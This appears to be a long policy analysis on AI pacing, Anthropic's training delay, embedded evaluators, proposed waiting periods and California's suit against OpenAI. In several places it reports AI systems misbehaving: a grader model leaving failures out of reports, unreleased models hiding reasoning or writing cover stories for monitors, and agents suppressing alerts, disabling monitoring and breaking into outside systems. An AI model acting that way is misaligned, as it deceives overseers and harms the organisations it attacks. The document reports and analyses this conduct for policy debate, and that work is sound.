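A flaw can also pass from a model to its successor, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. Developers use existing models to write training tasks and grade answers. If a grader tends to leave obstacles out of its own reports, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes does, it may give full marks to a tidy report that omits a failed experiment. Reinforcement learning would then teach the new model to write more reports like that. If the new model grades the next one, the habit may get stronger while the scores still look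 normal. To find the fault, people have to compare a sample of the reports with what the agents actually did, which is slow work that a company in a hurry is likely to cut.

Outside checks on internal use are still weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the danger from misaligned models in October using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. McCandlish says the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised are separate from METR's project. Amodei wants them to help assess training processes as well as finished models, which would involve them well before a release decision.

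### What withholding a release achieves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models far more capable than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

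The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Mills gives no test results showing how often the models misbehaved. But two dozen sources is a lot for such a story, and other evidence supports their account. METR confirmed that Anthropic had stronger unreleased models, and OpenAI's system cards show that reading a model's reasoning has become less reliable. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Exame (2026) noted that neither company announced a general halt.

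Both companies were debating the option of keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. If that is right, the value of withholding a release depends on the danger in question.

| Danger | Effect of withholding the release |
|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Prevents it, as long as access controls hold |
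| Competitors copy its abilities by questioning it | Largely prevents it |
| Thieves steal the weights | Little effect, since the weights are on the developer's servers either way |
| Agents escape and attack outsiders | Reduces the number of copies at work, but not the risk from those used in research |
| Agents corrupt the developer's research | No effect |
| Capabilities outrun safety work | Little effect, or a harmful one if the developer gives the spare computing power to research |

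Withholding a model from release works well against misuse but poorly against misalignment. Anthropic worried mainly about what customers might do with Claude Mythos Preview, so restricting the customers made sense. Staff worry about what the models in Mills' report might do themselves, and those models have the most access inside the developer's own systems.

Releasing a model that is already dangerous inside the company adds the risk of misuse and lets competitors learn from it. Anthropic's reply could also serve as an excuse to release, because someone might argue that selling such a model adds little risk. Keeping the model internal has drawbacks too, because outsiders cannot test it and may not know that it exists, and only the developer benefits from it. A company whose agents double its pace gains three months on a rival without such agents for every three months that it keeps them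 to itself.

This could not last long, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and would soon be unable to pay for its computing power by selling old ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which the company sells access through particular products for business, science and mathematics but keeps the full model inside. This would bring in revenue and limit misuse, but the company's researchers would go on using the full model.

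A developer that withholds a model because it cannot control the model should also restrict how its own staff use it. Staff might use it only to find out what is wrong with it, and keep it out of the training of its successor until they know. OpenAI's September halt came close to this for 11 days, because it stopped internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. Delaying training goes further, because nobody can use a model that has not been trained.

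## Anthropic's training delay and the proposed waiting period

Anthropic put off training its next frontier model in the autumn of 2026. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, in the second of two essays about slowing down. He also asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors.

### From the employees' letter to the second essay

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower AI development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI. Some signatories therefore set the pace of development themselves, but signing the letter did not slow it.

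On 12 September Amodei published a plan. He was worried by the growing role of AI in building AI, and by the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models have the faults that researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

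The plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

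Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." This was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei had ruled out a halt to training. But readers had no idea what the company would give up by pacing until the second essay gave some dates and numbers.

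### What Anthropic did

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it decided that the models needed better alignment and security than it could provide at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

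Anthropic had known faults to work on. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July the UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment, security and other safety work are exempt.

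| Step | Status on 30 November | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moved from November to January | In force, and Anthropic may extend it | Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, but not the original date |
| No general release of new frontier models | In force until misuse detection improves | Whether a model is on sale, but not whether it would otherwise have been ready |
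| Technical staff moved from capabilities to alignment and security | Dozens moved, more than 100 to follow | Very little without access to staff records |
| Security repairs | More than 18,000 issues fixed, by Anthropic's count | Very little, since the number does not show how serious they were |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | An experiment, which Anthropic may lengthen | Nothing, unless evaluators inspect the records of its use |
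| Embedded evaluators | In place since October | METR can publish its own findings |

Amodei describes these as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". The company dropped its promise to pause in February, so it can still reverse most of these steps without breaking a commitment.

The training delay is hard to verify because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But its author, a persistent critic of the company, believes that Anthropic did move something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe that there was a delay, but not that Anthropic lost six weeks of progress.

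A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, since the company finished training three models between July and October. Anthropic could answer it by showing METR the schedule it had before deciding on the delay and letting METR say publicly whether the dates had changed.

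Moving more than 100 skilled people to security and alignment may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because they are unavailable for capabilities research for as long as they stay in those roles.

### Who the embedded evaluators are and what they may publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic restricts architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

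METR's team has the highest of three levels of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations, such as one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
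| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have similar roles at OpenAI, which promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are much better than those of METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed, which the company redacted heavily. Outside pressure may have influenced them, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could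 publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR, which Anthropic itself chose, can only publish. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice, because companies with nothing else to hide still have intellectual property to protect.

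Six people are enough to check a 14-day wait. They would need a list of the jobs that used the new model and a sample of what those jobs did. The hardest part would be judging what qualifies for the exemption. For example, a tool that finds errors in training data might make a model both safer and more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases, but he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish the records.

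### The proposed law, and what OpenAI proposes

Amodei wants Congress to require five things of frontier developers:

- A risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents.
- Testing by government agencies or by organisations that the government licenses.
- Embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.
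- A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
- Capability thresholds, with power to block the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as releases, so it would also cover research agents that never go on sale. Amodei would allow states to set stricter rules, and thezvi quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes.

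OpenAI's leaders put more weight on thresholds. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds. Eight days later, within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman introduced it with the line, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they ask other developers to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, Altman and Brockman give no numerical threshold or timetable.

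A waiting period is easier to enforce than a threshold because it mostly requires tracking dates and keeping honest records. To enforce a threshold, somebody has to measure a model's capability and judge whether its safeguards are good enough, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But a waiting period expires whether or not anyone has learned anything, and it delays careful and careless developers equally, while a threshold can hold back a careless developer indefinitely. Amodei proposes both. If the tests behind the thresholds prove easy to pass, the waiting period would still guarantee some time for study.

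Anthropic's earlier lobbying makes the proposal harder to take at face value. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a draft bill Anthropic promoted to Congress in October was much weaker. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part.

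Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in the November essay but does not believe Anthropic will fight for them. As quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to take a position on it. This is a fair test because Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. The draft's weakness is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October, but it does not show that the November proposal is bad.

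### How much a waiting period would slow research

Anthropic released Claude models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. A 60-day wait is longer than each of these intervals. If Anthropic had released each model on the day its training ended and then used it to help build the next, it could not have kept this schedule under the proposed law.

This is only a rough guide, because the wait would run from the end of training and a developer may test a model for weeks or months before releasing it. If a model finished training on 1 May and came out on 9 June, a 60-day wait would end on 30 June, only three weeks after release. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos models from February to June. If the wait had begun in February, even a 90-day wait would have ended before the public could use a model of that class.

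The rule also would not cover some releases, because a cheaper or slightly improved model may not advance the frontier. The developer would probably argue that many of its models do not, so the law would need to define clearly what counts as an advance. A developer can also start work on its next model before finishing the current one. Anthropic described an overlapping release schedule in its prospectus, and researchers could keep working with their older models during a wait.

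The delay is therefore shorter than the wait. Suppose the next model requires 100 days of research with the existing model's help. A new model then arrives that would make that work either 1.25 or 4 times as fast.

| Wait before the new model may help | Total time if it is 1.25 times as fast | Total time if it is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 25 days |
| 14 days | 83 days | 36 days |
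| 60 days | 92 days | 70 days |
| 90 days | 98 days | 93 days |

With a 60-day wait and the slower model, researchers do the first 60 days of work in the old way and the remaining 40 days' worth in 32 days, so they lose only 12 days. With the faster model they lose 45. The wait has little effect while AI helps only a little, but a much larger effect once AI does most of the work, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. However good the models become, a 60-day wait allows about six rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely limit the process, since it would allow 26.

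The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
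| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Under the same model, the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He also stresses that all the estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

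If these estimates are even roughly right, the experiment that Anthropic describes as a small first step would slow AI more than the pretraining delay that made headlines, provided Anthropic continues the experiment. But the delay is also meant to give Anthropic six weeks to improve security before there is a model to steal, and that work may protect the model for its whole life. Estimates of when dangerous capabilities will arrive do not include this benefit.

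### Whether slowing down is enough

Lifland's main objection is that Amodei relies too heavily on action within the United States. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

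Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and he supports three bills for this purpose, according to thezvi. By Amodei's own figures, American developers could wait 60 to 90 days and stay ahead, but they would lose a substantial part of their lead. He says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up roughly 30% to 80% of that lead. That leaves little room for a second precaution of the same kind, so Lifland is right that a slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement. However, this is a reason to seek an agreement in addition to the wait, and Amodei's September plan included one.

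In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

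A sufficiently high risk could outweigh both the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states developing it first, so Amodei's case against a pause depends mostly on his belief that developers can build AI safely. A ban has practical problems, since regulators would have to recognise a superintelligent model before anybody finished training it, and Congress cannot bind Chinese developers. But the bill would give researchers more time than a 90-day wait. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that Amodei's rules would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. The table above supports him, because even a 90-day wait allows several generations of models a year.

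Others think Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six generations of Claude remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each would gain 84 days in total. He considers that hopelessly little from a company that could abandon the project. His figure is generous because it assumes all progress stops during each wait.

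A commenter under StanislavKrym's post explains Anthropic's refusal with illustrative odds. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, but only 60% when a less careful rival does, stopping alone makes the outcome worse. This holds only if stopping doesn't change what others do. Stopping would be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of persuading governments to impose a general slowdown, assuming the slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Anthropic's decision also depends on its belief that it is the safer developer, which every developer has an interest in believing about itself.

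### Who would gain from the rules

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of wanting rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he also says that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches argues that a developer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with a fraction of the money.

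The objection has some force against testing and licensing, whose costs weigh more on a small company. It is much weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. The wait would hold back the leader most, because the leader has the strongest model to put to work, and followers could catch up in the meantime. For this reason, some of Anthropic's critics make the opposite accusation, that the company has fallen behind and wants the law to make its rivals wait. The two accusations can hardly both be true of the same rule. Publishing the definition of a frontier model and the reasons for each decision to block one would be a more practical protection against favouritism. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid secretive and arbitrary judgements.

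If Anthropic holds back alone, it does not slow Google's work, and customers who tire of waiting for the next Claude can buy from Google instead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

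The wait has been short so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, nine days before Gemini 4 Neon, so it entered the hold with a new product to sell. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so a hold lasting until spring would cost it far more than the first three weeks did.

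## What laws and public authorities have restrained

Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. American officials already have one improvised way to block a model, the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The American laws written for frontier AI are much milder and mainly require developers to publish documents. California's suit against OpenAI, the most ambitious state action over how a developer tests its models, relies on laws that long predate chatbots.

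A public measure can make a developer disclose information, put the model through tests, block it, or punish the developer afterwards.

| Measure | Duty or power | Internal deployment | Maximum penalty | In force | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (disclosure) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | Covered by the framework and by risk summaries sent to the state | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No penalty publicly known |
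| New York's RAISE Act (disclosure) | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 | None yet |
| Executive Order 14409 (testing) | Voluntary government testing for up to 30 days | Can test models under development, but does not restrict their use | None | 2 June 2026 | Unclear, because the testing framework is secret |
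| White House Accord (testing) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Left to the companies | None | 29 September 2026 | No release known to have changed |
| EU AI Act (testing and blocking) | Assess and reduce serious risks; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly outside its reach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | No withdrawal order publicly known |
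| US export controls (blocking) | A licence before foreigners may have access | Covers foreign staff | Fines and prison | Long-standing | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws (punishment) | No unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices; no public nuisance | Covered | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Long-standing | Suit against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 |

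### Disclosure

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Unusually, this duty covers research agents that are never released to customers. But the office cannot order a company to change its plans in response.

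SB 53 lets each developer write its own rules and then makes those rules binding. The first public dispute came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). They disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework required. Such a law gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

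Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents could therefore break into Hugging Face without clearly triggering the duty to report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. At the third-quarter rate, a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of turnover, would be roughly $2 billion.

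California and New York both considered rules that might have stopped a release, but adopted ones that require documentation instead. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have set safety and testing requirements for large models, and set up a working group instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped the ban.

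California's two 2026 laws concern the people who check AI models. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to designate private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 began as a proposal to require AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. Such laws could make outside assessments more credible, but neither original proposal included a power to block a release. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, so developers increasingly have to satisfy several states at once.

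### Testing

The federal government's testing programme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them even to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify based on classified tests of cyber capability, so a model that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

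An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it in May because he worried that American companies would lose their lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). David Sacks, the adviser who later defended the Fable 5 controls, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. He also said the order was meant for models with a large jump in cyber capability, not every new version, CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. If he is right, the administration designed the programme to avoid delaying releases. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release would have fitted within the 30-day window.

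Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their unreleased models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it has no permanent legal standing, and no law requires a company to wait for its results before releasing a model.

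The order bars the use of its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence, but this restriction covers only the order's own provisions. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 under export-control law. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and harm to its reputation, a risk that was hard for any developer to ignore after June.

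The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies are participating. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a test has ever led a company to postpone a model.

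The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires even less. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the Accord in court. It may still give directors a reason to ask questions before a release. It added little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already promised embedded evaluators.

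### The European Union's power to block

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority general power over frontier releases. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

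A developer does not need the Commission's approval before launch, so the Commission will usually act after the model is on sale. It also has little power over a model that stays in California, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market. Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice agree to assess risks during development, but an American developer could keep a research agent out of Europe and still use it in the United States.

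### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI's operating company and the foundation that controls it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The suit concerns how the company tests its models, which is internal work that a veto on release does not cover.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He argues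 that the potential harm to companies, public bodies and people online from testing without proper safeguards outweighs the testing's value to society.

Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The older laws suit the case better because they do not require anyone to have been hurt, and they let a judge order a company to change its practices.

Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His best evidence is probably OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the break-in, when staff traced suspicious activity to a test run and let it continue. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress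 alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). Not all of these incidents were on the scale of July's attack, and some may have been trivial. But if OpenAI gave the impression that its public list was complete, the gap between the two numbers supports the deception claim more than any single incident does.

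Bonta wants an injunction that would make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also seeks any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But in deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. If a million Californians had each received one, the maximum for two defendants would be $5 billion.

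OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports it published and the safeguards it has added since July. Being singled out is a fair objection to selective enforcement, since Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into other organisations. But the argument could weaken OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every laboratory has identified. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint also says that OpenAI has itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

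The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. He says in the complaint that OpenAI answered with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

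No court has ruled on any of this. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might order better safeguards and that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. The fuller account may prove more valuable, since the public has only OpenAI's word on the warnings it missed. A settlement could prevent both. The suit has not slowed OpenAI's releases so far, and the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Bonta filed.

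### Other suits and inquiries

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had sued over the same breach on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group relies on California's computer-crime statute and wants a judge to bar OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no basis (Playtech, *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*). The group was not a victim of the breach, which is a serious difficulty because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. That condition does not apply to the attorney general. Hugging Face, which could show a loss more easily, decided not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power.

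Days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court to suspend further AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade site Sostav. That order would be far broader than anything Bonta seeks. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to people who use ChatGPT, a product already on sale. Florida sued first, as its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

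Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI explain the July breach and have told it to preserve its records, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is conducting an inquiry into the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. Australia, whose government sites OpenAI's agents had entered, has held a parliamentary hearing. Australian legislators can question a company in public and propose laws, but they cannot veto a release decision made in San Francisco.

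### Has any authority stopped or delayed a release?

The US government did both in June 2026, though not under a law written for AI. European privacy regulators did something similar in 2023 with less capable models.

| Date | Product | What the authority did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks |
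| June 2023 | Google's Bard chatbot | Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not supplied enough information on privacy | The EU launch slipped by about a month |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign users | Anthropic took both models offline for everybody; Fable 5 was gone for 18 days |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release | OpenAI at first limited the models to selected partners |

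Only the Italian order and the Fable 5 letter were legally binding, and both concerned products already in use. Officials delayed the launches of Bard and GPT-5.6 without a formal order. GPT-5.6 Sol was public by the time its agents took part in the July breach, so its delay lasted about two and a half weeks at most. *Fables*, a commentary on the episode, calls the treatment of Anthropic far more heavy-handed than OpenAI's voluntary arrangement. *The Once and Future Fable 5* calls the combination an "ad hoc licensing regime". That seems accurate, because OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after watching the government shut down a competitor's best model.

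No authority is publicly known to have blocked a frontier model before its first release or stopped a training run, whether under SB 53, the AI Act or any other law.

Companies have also held models back because they expected legal trouble. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though no regulator had forbidden the release. Such decisions usually delay a product in only one region, so they do little to reduce a danger that can cross borders. Companies may also make them to put pressure on regulators.

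It is harder to say how much legal risk influenced OpenAI's restraint in the autumn. Florida was already seeking a court order restricting new models when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but no court had ordered the company to do so, and it attributed the decision to the model's behaviour in tests. Lawsuits may still have made the decision easier.

### Objections to blocking powers

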